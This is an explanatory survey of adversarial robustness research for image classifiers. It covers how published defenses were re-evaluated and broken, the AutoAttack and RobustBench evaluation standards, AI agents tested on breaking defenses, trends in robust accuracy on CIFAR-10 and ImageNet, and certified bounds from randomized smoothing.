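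Some defenses, when added to adversarial training, left models less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding masks the gradient, so the attack its designers used during training was weak, and the model never learned to resist strong ones. Its accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with 47% for the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The k-winners-take-all defense removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

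ME-Net is a small exception to this pattern. A version without adversarial training kept 15% accuracy under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged and repaired images had apparently made the classifier a little more robust. They caution that other ideas on their list might also have some merit, because their aim was to test whether the original evaluations were adequate.

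Several of the thirteen defenses failed for reasons that had little to do with masking. Existing techniques were enough to break the diverse ensemble, whose original evaluation ran attacks for just ten steps. The ensemble's accuracy was 48% under the original attack code. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps cut it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to 0%.

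The code for the error-correcting defense computed an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but made the gradients unstable on a computer. The paper reported almost 40% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5, which already suggested a problem with the evaluation. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy with ten categories.

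The problem with the asymmetrical defense was subtler: its designers tested it with a reasonable attack, but the attack wasted part of its budget raising the scores of all the wrong categories at once, when fooling the model requires raising only one. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one category at a time and kept the best result, which accounts for the drop from 55% to 37%. They had initially expected this defense to hold.

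### Sabre

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of an input before classifying it. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the reported numbers were impossible, including an accuracy of about 93% at a budget of 0.5. Another result was suspicious because the model was more accurate on a set of spoken commands under attack (96%) than normally (84%). Carlini changed one line of code, and the robust accuracy fell to zero. The designers released three revised versions in about a month, and he defeated each with another one-line change.

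| Version | Why the original attack failed | Carlini's change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test code replaced a usable gradient with a crude approximation | Removed the approximation | 0% |
| 2 | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added an approximation for that step | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0%, down from 90% |
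| 4 | The gradient pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of each step | 4%, down from 100% |

The third version is the rounding example from the start of this section. In the first, the designers got a misleading result by using BPDA, a standard remedy, on a defense that did not need it. This threw away the good gradient the defense already had.

The evidence is slightly weaker for two of the versions. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for the second one because the designers could not provide theirs. That version also kept 79% accuracy on MNIST, although simply turning every pixel black or white, an idea from 2017, had kept 87%. For the fourth version, the designers did not check the adversarial examples Carlini sent them, but they acknowledged that his first change reduced the accuracy to zero.

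In their reply, Diallo and Patras wrote that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean the most effective of several existing attacks. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre outside the paper's scope. They also argued that even if successful changes exist at a budget of 0.5, no attack is guaranteed to find them. That is true, but if such changes exist and their evaluation missed them, it overstated the model's robustness.

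### Disputes and new cases in 2025 and 2026

Re-evaluations can contain bugs too, so a reported break needs checking as much as a reported defense. In 2024 researchers reported reducing the accuracy of a multi-resolution self-ensemble, which combines predictions from versions of an image at different resolutions, to nearly zero. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), their code mistakenly allowed changes of about 83/255, about ten times the intended limit of 8/255. The note maintains that the defense keeps "meaningful robustness" within the intended limit, but it presents one side of a dispute and does not establish how robust the defense is.

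This kind of error is easier to catch than gradient masking. Anyone with the original and attacked images can measure the distance between them and check the model's output on the attacked one. There is no comparably simple check for a claim that no successful attack exists.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) shows how much the result of an adaptive test can depend on its settings. It proposes a defense for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tests it with an attack designed both to cause an error and to avoid a detector. The defense's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% when the attack put no weight on avoiding the detector. It fell to 27.2% at a weight of 0.1, but rose to 34.7% at a weight of 1 because the attack was optimized too heavily for avoiding the detector. Testing only at a weight of 1 would have overstated robust accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The defense still did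 far better than the unprotected model, which scored 0.3%, but these are its designers' own figures, and outsiders may find a stronger attack.

Privacy researchers have made similar mistakes. In a model inversion attack, an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that defenses often changed the gradients these attacks rely on, but the defenses' designers kept testing with attacks that weren't adapted to the change. Simple adjustments to the attacks recovered much more of the private data.

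### Which defenses survived

Two of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 were about as robust as claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The other, cascade adversarial training, used adversarial examples made against an earlier model to train a new one. Its accuracy was only about 15% at half that budget, but its designers had already tested it with a strong attack and claimed no more than 16%.

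Certified defenses, which Athalye and colleagues did not test, also survived, in the sense that no new attack can invalidate a correct proof.

Adversarial training and certified defenses both deal directly with the worst allowed change, the first by training against it and the second by proving a limit on its effect. Most of the broken defenses instead tried to clean up the image, add randomness or detect traces of an attack. These methods can work against the attacks their designers had in mind, but an attacker who knows about them can look for changes that survive the cleaning or leave no trace.

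Adversarial training also adds nothing to the finished model that would block the gradient. The model is an ordinary network with different weights, so standard attacks can use its gradient as they would any other network's. The robustness claimed for it was also more modest. Athalye and colleagues confirmed a robust accuracy of 47% for adversarial training, compared with the 80% originally claimed for thermometer encoding.

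The defenses that survived were still not good enough for general use. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training remains robust in tests but is hard to scale to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and helps little against types of change not included in the training. It also says that randomized smoothing, a certified method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, usually guarantees protection only against changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

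### Was everything broken?

The five re-evaluations tested 34 defenses: defensive distillation, ten detectors, nine defenses from 2018, thirteen from 2020, and Sabre. Only two performed fully as claimed, a failure rate of 94%. This rate can't be applied to all published defenses, because the 34 were not a random sample and are equal to only about 2% of the 1,652 papers that *AutoAdvExBench* identified as possibly about defenses.

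Sabre's failure is almost no evidence about the average defense, because its published results included an impossible number. Distillation was an unusually prominent target. Carlini writes that he and his co-authors picked the thirteen defenses of 2020 because they "looked interesting". Their rule of one defense per idea makes the sample more varied but less representative. If a hundred papers propose small improvements to adversarial training and ten propose new ways to filter images, the rule gives both ideas the same weight. If the improvements to adversarial training mostly hold up, the sample's failure rate will then be too high for published defenses as a whole. *AutoAdvExBench*, which collected 46 reproducible defenses, also avoided near-duplicates, so its failure rate would have the same limitation.

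Researchers may also be less likely to write up failed attacks, which are harder to publish than successful ones. This would make the published failure rate for defenses higher than the true rate, though nobody knows by how much.

Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. The defenses from 2018 and 2020 had all passed peer review at leading conferences. Carlini estimates that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS at the time each received between fifty and a hundred defense papers. The rejected papers were probably worse on average, as were many that were only posted online.

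The ICLR 2018 study is the best basis for an estimate because it covered every accepted paper that met a stated rule. Seven of the nine defenses (78%) failed. If we treat the nine as a random sample of similar papers, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 40% to 97%, so nearly all such defenses might fail, or more than half might work. The estimate applies only to defenses without proofs, from one conference, in a year when few designers tested their work with strong adaptive attacks.

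The word "broken" also covers very different results. Error-correcting codes fell from 57% accuracy under attack to under 5%. Mixup inference fell from 57% to 43.9%, so its claim was wrong, but the model was still fairly robust by the standards of the time. Tramèr and colleagues counted both defenses as circumvented because they were testing the claims, but the two results differ as evidence of whether the field produced any robust models.

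So not every defense was broken, but none of the CIFAR-10 defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies kept a large advantage over plain adversarial training, although several had claimed one. The thirteen defenses of 2020 covered many different ideas, so one bad approach is unlikely to explain this. When designers claim that a new defense without a proof is far better than adversarial training, the most likely explanation is that they tested it with too weak an attack.

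## Why did weak evaluations keep being published, and what improved?

Testing an image defense means searching for an allowed change to the image that makes the model give a wrong answer. Anyone can check a successful change in seconds, and Carlini says he needs at most two days to tell whether such a defense works. Yet reviewers at leading conferences accepted badly tested defenses for years, including Sabre as late as 2024.

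A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but an unsuccessful one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Measured accuracy is high in both cases. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy under one gradient attack was 79.7%, so it looked almost invulnerable. Three other attacks cut its accuracy to between 41% and 48%, and it classified only 40.2% of the images correctly under all four. As with defensive distillation, the model's scores were so far apart that the gradient rounded to zero, and a standard gradient attack worked much better once Croce and Hein scaled the scores down.

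### Why authors and reviewers missed the flaws

Lack of awareness of adaptive attacks can explain only the early failures. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses faced an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Many designers, though, reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers were partly to blame, because they usually showed only the final, successful attack and not how researchers had found it. The team used existing techniques to break the thirteen defenses they studied, so the designers could have done the same.

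The designers also had little to gain from trying harder to break their own defenses. Carlini describes someone who has spent six months on a defense and could now spend more time attacking it. If the attack succeeds, there is no paper, since conferences rarely accept negative results. He doubts that anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation. All thirteen teams released their code or supplied it on request, which supports his view, since people hiding a weak test would be unlikely to share their code.

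Even when researchers are honest, lenient tests can lead to mostly wrong publications if many teams try ideas and publish the ones that seem to succeed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 teams each try an idea and only five of the ideas work. If the teams' tests pass all five, plus 20% of the other 95, then 24 teams have something to publish and 19 of them (79%) are wrong.

Few reviewers knew how to catch these papers. Carlini points out that so many defenses are submitted to each big conference that some will reach only reviewers who are not experts in testing them. If half of all reviewers could recognize a bad evaluation and each paper had three reviewers chosen at random, one paper in eight would have no reviewer who could recognize one. With 75 submissions, that is about nine papers per conference.

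Carlini also blames reviewers. In his experience, they wanted a defense to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and rejected good papers that claimed protection only against a more limited attacker. He thinks nearly all the sweeping claims were false, so this preference would favor papers that were wrong. He gives no acceptance figures, though, and there are exceptions. ICLR 2018, for example, accepted cascade adversarial training despite its very modest claim.

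Corrections came only after publication, if at all. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten defense papers on arXiv, there was one paper devoted to re-evaluating earlier defenses. This work is slow and brings little credit. In the ICLR 2018 study, re-implementing the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers do not usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attackers look for failures that many defenses share and publish eight or more breaks together. Until a break is published, other teams may build on a defense that does not work or compare their results with incorrect ones.

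The corrections also became less informative. In his slides *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini credits the broken defenses of 2016 to 2018 with new lessons, including gradient masking and the importance of what an attack is designed to maximize. After he and his co-authors broke the thirteen newer defenses, he concluded that these had failed in basically the same way as the old ones.

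### Checks that expose a failed attack

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a long checklist. Each item is there because it would have revealed a flaw in several real evaluations. Four of the checks show how they work:

| Check | Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a many-step attack with a one-step attack | The many-step attack succeeds less often | A bad step size or a bug in the attack |
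| Compare an attack that uses gradients with one that does not | The attack without gradients finds errors the other missed | Gradient masking |
| Double the number of steps | The attack succeeds more often | The original attack stopped too early |
| Fix the defense's random choices | The attack still fails | The attack is faulty, since randomness can't be what stops it |

The first two checks work because an attacker with more options can't do worse if he uses them well. An attacker allowed a hundred steps could stop after one, and an attacker who knows the gradient could ignore it. If the attacker with more options does worse, the search must have gone wrong, and evaluators can tell this without knowing how robust the model is.

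The guide also tells researchers to count an image as safe only if all the attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, but on different halves. Listing the results separately gives 50% robust accuracy for each attack, but the true figure is zero because every image has a successful attack.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defense could pass every check, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses, does not pass them all. In his slides, Carlini calls tests done only as a formality "cargo cult evaluations".

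It is hard to say how much the guide helped. Adaptive attacks had started to spread before it came out, and Croce and Hein found that some papers whose authors tried to follow it still overstated robustness. The guide also works only if someone applies it, and Carlini lists seven of its recommendations that Sabre's designers did not follow. In their published results, the model was more accurate against a hundred-step attack than against a one-step attack, which is the first warning sign in the table. They had not tried a gradient-free attack or one using random noise. A reviewer with the checklist could have spotted all this without running any code.

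### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the skill of the person running it. This was realistic for image classifiers because, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, simple search algorithms that need little compute break image defenses far more effectively than people can. In most other areas of computer security, the best attacks still depend on human ingenuity.

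Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss.** This is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself. It begins with steps of twice the budget and takes 100 in all. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if it has stopped making progress, and goes back to the best point so far.
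- **Auto-PGD with a new loss.** This version aims at nine wrong categories in turn and uses a loss that large scores can't disable.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and then one checks whether that change is within the budget.
- **Square Attack.** This attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so masking the gradient does not affect it.

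The new loss is a ratio. In its basic form, before it aims at a particular wrong category, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct category, the maximum is the highest score of any wrong category, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct category scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5. The usual loss depends on the scale of the scores, which is how defensive distillation could disable it.

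Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent defense papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The designers of the remaining model had already attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation.

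So nearly every paper had overstated robustness, but 36 of the 49 models (73%) were within 10 points of the claim. This is a much better record than in the hand-picked re-evaluations, probably because many of the models were variants of adversarial training. The true record may be worse, because AutoAttack is weaker than an attack tailored to one defense and some designers never supplied their models. Randomized defenses did badly. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six randomized models, using attacks adapted to average over the randomness, and in seven of the tests accuracy was more than 10 points below the claim.

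### RobustBench's rules for admission

With a standard test, researchers can rank defenses publicly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up such a ranking for models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories) and ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

RobustBench admits only models that AutoAttack can test reliably. A model's gradient must generally be nonzero, which rules out defenses that round their inputs. The model must always give the same answer for the same image, so it can't use randomness. It also can't solve an optimization problem to classify an image, because that makes the gradient very slow or impossible to compute.

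Designers must also publish a paper about their method and hand over the trained model. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. A team may temporarily enter its own AutoAttack result without sharing the model, but the organizers mark it as unverified in the ranking and may remove it later. Having the organizers run the test addresses the incentive problem more directly than a checklist does, because they gain nothing from a high score.

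Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the ranking, and that randomness can be useful, since some certified defenses depend on it. They preferred to leave out some good defenses rather than list bad ones with inflated scores. This was a reasonable choice, because the excluded types of defense had so often turned out to be gradient masking. But someone with a new defense of an excluded type can't use the ranking to show that it works.

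### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

AutoAttack tries only some of the allowed changes, so, like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound. For one MNIST model trained to make such proofs easier, Croce and Hein report an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so the true figure lies within a range of less than one point. Most models have no useful lower bound, so nobody knows how far their true robust accuracy falls below the AutoAttack result.

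A defense's true robust accuracy can be far below the figure AutoAttack gives. The k-winners-take-all defense was published with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. Testing with AutoAttack showed that this was false by reducing accuracy to 18.5%, but even that figure was much too high. Croce and colleagues got 7.4% when they reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense reduced the accuracy of a version of it almost to zero.

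In this case, Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based attacks, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 additional points. RobustBench marks such entries as possibly unreliable and invites outsiders to attack them. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the ranking also shows the lower accuracy.

The other danger is that designers adapt to the test. Athalye and colleagues insist that an adaptive attack has to come after the defense is final, much like a test on data the model has never seen. But designers can run AutoAttack as often as they like during development. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model that are all truly 50% robust, and AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of each by a random amount between zero and five points. The team will pick the version with the highest score, which will be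 close to 55%, and report an improvement that does not exist. Croce and colleagues pointed out this risk from the start, so they asked for outside attacks as well.

Tramèr and colleagues go further, saying that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied. Croce and Hein do not really disagree, because they propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses. A low AutoAttack score is enough to refute a claim of high robustness, but someone still has to try to break a model that scores well, using attacks designed for it.

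Neither the guide nor AutoAttack ended bad testing. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still complain of unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and they built a benchmark to find the best implementations of the attacks. But the guide and AutoAttack are still used. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the guide's checklist as the reason for testing its models with AutoAttack.

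### Can AI agents do the checking?

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can do the part that AutoAttack leaves to people. It gave AI agents a defense's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. Agents could also read the paper about the defense, although this did not help. They had to return altered versions of the images, and a defense counted as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy.

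They selected 211 papers with code but could not get most of the defenses to run after a few hours of effort, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which are real ideas from the literature rewritten to be as easy to analyze as possible.

The 2025 preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses (75%) but only six or nine of the 51 real ones (it gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer simplified defenses (13) but more real ones (11). In the version published later that year, a combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defenses and 37% of the real ones.

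The researchers divided the task into four steps, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the real code:

| Step | Defenses for which the agent succeeded (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Run the model in a standard form | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack that breaks the defense | 11 |

Half of the agent's 40 failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. These are software problems more than security problems, but the agents also had trouble with gradient masking. When a gradient pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

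Messy code explains only part of the gap in scores between simplified and real code, because the two sets contain different defenses and some of the real ones are fairly robust. One is TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. AutoAttack left it with 53.1% accuracy, more than half of its clean accuracy of 84.9%, so probably no agent could "break" it by the benchmark's definition. The highest possible score is therefore below 100%, which makes 37% a better result than it looks.

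The scores are also old. The creators' public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models. Current agents are much better programmers and would probably score higher, though it is unclear by how much. On a related task, *Claudini* reports that AI agents invented attacks on language models that outperformed existing ones.

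If such agents became reliable, conferences could afford to check defenses before publication. In the 2025 tests, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Even at the higher price, a conference could check 75 submissions for about $280, plus the time to get the code running. It could avoid much of that work by requiring authors to submit code that runs. Authors would then have a reason to attack their own defense seriously, since the conference would do so anyway. Reviewers could easily confirm a reported break, so they would not need to trust the agent.

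A defense that survived the agent's attack could still be flawed. Suppose 80 of 100 submitted defenses are flawed, and the agent breaks 40% of the flawed ones. It removes 32 papers, but 48 of the remaining 68 (71%) are still flawed, so survival is very weak evidence that a defense works. If the agent broke 90% of the flawed ones, only 8 of the remaining 28 (29%) would be flawed. Authors could also run the same agent before submitting and keep whichever version it fails to break, as they can with AutoAttack. Conferences could make this harder by using a newer agent than authors had, and by having it design its attack only after authors submit the final model.

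## How much measured robustness did the work produce?

In RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues from 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71%. Both figures come from AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, so they are directly comparable, unlike the figures that designers report for their own defenses. An ordinary network in the same ranking classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

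### What raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

These entries in the ranking show the main steps:

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, a different loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, also with extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
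| 2021 | New ways to crop and combine the training images | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images instead of extra photographs | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Better training methods account for about half of the 30-point gain. This is clearest among models that use the same network design (WideResNet-34-10) and no training images beyond CIFAR-10's own. The best of these had a robust accuracy of 44.04% in 2017, 53.08% in 2019, 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. The 2019 gain came from TRADES, which trains a model to classify the original image correctly and to give nearly the same output for the attacked version. The 2020 method disturbs both the images and the network's weights during training. The 2024 entries of this kind score slightly below the best one from 2022, so there may be little left to gain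 this way.

The other half came from more data and larger networks. In October 2020, one team trained a very large network with and without extra photographs. The photographs raised its robust accuracy from 57.20% to 65.88%. A smaller network with the same kind of extra data reached 62.80%, so the larger size added about three points.

Researchers then replaced the extra photographs with images from generators trained on CIFAR-10. The quality of these images matters as well as their number. In 2021 a mid-sized network trained with 100 million generated images had a robust accuracy of 63.44%. In 2023 the same design reached 67.31% with 20 million images from a better generator, although the training may have differed in other ways too.

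Wu, Song and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, training one design on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under a 40-step attack, somewhat weaker than AutoAttack, rose from 56.85% with real images alone to 73.77% when nine-tenths of the images were generated. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. The design was a transformer, a type of network that overfits easily when data is scarce, so other designs may benefit less.

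### The slowdown after 2020

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. He was fairly optimistic in 2020 because the trend pointed to about 90% by 2024, but he says "we plateaued" instead.

Record accuracy under attack rose by 21.8 points from 2017 to October 2020, but by only 7.8 points from then until 2024. Each point is harder to gain as accuracy approaches 100%, so the ratio of right to wrong answers under attack is a fairer measure. This ratio also grew more slowly after 2020. It rose from 0.79 to 1.93 in the first period, a factor of 2.5, and to 2.80 in the second, a factor of 1.5.

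But the slowdown disappears if we leave out models that used extra photographs. Among the remaining models, the best robust accuracy in October 2020 was 57.20%. The 2024 leader also counts as a model without extra photographs, because RobustBench does not treat generated images as extra data. The record without extra photographs therefore rose by 16.5 points in less than four years, compared with 13.2 points in the three years before. Part of the later gain only matched what models with extra photographs had already achieved, so it does not appear in the overall record.

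There is less sign of progress since 2024. In April 2026 the ranking had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first. This could be because fewer teams submit their models, and better ones may exist. In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76% for a model that is not in the ranking. Its robust accuracy is 3.9 points above the older record they compare it with, but 1.3 points above the current leader's.

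A stronger attack overturned another apparent record. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished model to suppress small variations in its internal features. It raised the leading model's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that used a smooth approximation of the added operation cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the original result. Accuracy for an earlier CIFAR-10 model likewise rose from 71.07% to 72.08%, then fell to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows that accuracy rose from 42.67% to 44.78%, then fell to 42.25%.

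### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether researchers could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 with larger networks and more data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, one of which has this form when the images are of perfect quality:

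$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss, which combines errors on original and attacked images. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the dataset became.

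These formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and got 71.59% instead of 70.69%. They then used more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, to train the model that set the record of 73.71%.

The researchers predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimated would keep 25,000 top-end AI chips busy for 3,000 years. That is up to a billion times the computation used to set the record, and it would raise accuracy by about 16 percentage points, or roughly two points for every tenfold increase in computation.

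An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong. The formulas also describe only one family of networks and one way of training them, so a better method could change the prediction. They are more convincing as evidence that scaling up 2024 methods will not be enough to solve the problem.

To find out why accuracy was predicted to level off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and were right about 64% of the time on average. If we assume they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

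With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team concluded that 727 of the attacked images were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these images, most of the people had chosen the same wrong class as the model. When the team removed the invalid images from the test, the model's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

A change within the 8/255 budget can therefore still make a person misjudge the picture. These invalid images are also a sign of progress, because changes that mean nothing to a person can fool an ordinary network, while fooling a robust network sometimes requires making the picture look like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that images made to fool robust networks also fool people more often.

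The human test had only three participants, all from the research team. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people also misclassify some of the originals. The attack was designed to fool the model, so 90.46% does not measure how accurate people would be against an attack aimed at them. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Still, the test makes it very unlikely that 100% is the right target for this benchmark.

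### ImageNet and the cost in clean accuracy

ImageNet pictures are larger and come in 1,000 categories, and RobustBench tests them at half the budget, 4/255. *VanillaBench*, which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80% for the top ImageNet entry, another MeanSparse model. The same network had a robust accuracy of 59.56% without the added operation. That figure is safer because the gains from MeanSparse on both CIFAR datasets disappeared under a stronger attack.

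Newer network designs were one source of progress. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, by Singh, Croce and Hein, notes that earlier research on adversarial training mostly used small images and an older type of network. It proposes a training scheme that works across several modern designs. The average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models in the ranking rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024.

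Robust models still classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones do. *VanillaBench* measures this cost by comparing each robust model with a normally trained network of the same or a similar design:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average loss compared with a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.6 points |
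| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR figures are approximate because *VanillaBench* often used a related design when no result for the exact one was available. The loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points when only exact matches are counted. The ImageNet comparison uses only exact matches, but its ordinary networks were trained with older recipes. The loss would probably be larger against networks trained with newer ones.

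The loss is also larger if the alternative is the best ordinary model of any design. On ImageNet, that model has a clean accuracy of 91.00%, so it gets 9% of unaltered images wrong, while the top robust model gets 21% wrong. The robust model makes these extra errors whether or not anyone attacks it, so a company that rarely faces attacks could reasonably decide against using it.

On CIFAR-10, the best robust models now give up much less clean accuracy than earlier ones did. The top model in RobustBench's ranking has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network listed there, although the best ordinary model of any design reaches 99.5%. Robust and clean accuracy rose together for most of the period, so the gains in robustness did not come simply from giving up more clean accuracy.

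### How much robustness can be proven

Randomized smoothing gives a proven lower limit on robust accuracy. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than R, measured by L2 distance, can alter that answer, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy of the input. p must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ uses the normal distribution to convert p into a number of standard deviations.

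When an attacker changes the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof covers the worst case, in which all the wrong answers lie behind a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight toward it. The center of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. The right answer keeps its majority until the center reaches the boundary, which takes a change of size σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

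Suppose that input values run from 0 to 1, that σ is 0.5, and that the classifier gives the same answer on 90% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28,

$$R = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$$

An attacker could change one input value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by almost 3 steps each, without altering the answer.

The usual benchmark allows 8 steps for every value, which is an L2 distance of

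$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

To guarantee an answer at that distance with the same noise, p would have to be about 99.97%. The classifier could make a mistake on only one noisy copy in 4,000, even though the noise typically shifts each value by half the full brightness range. More noise would lower the required p but make the pictures even harder to recognize. The method is also slow, because estimating p reliably takes many copies. If 100,000 copies all received the same answer, one could be 99.9% confident that p was at least 99.993%.

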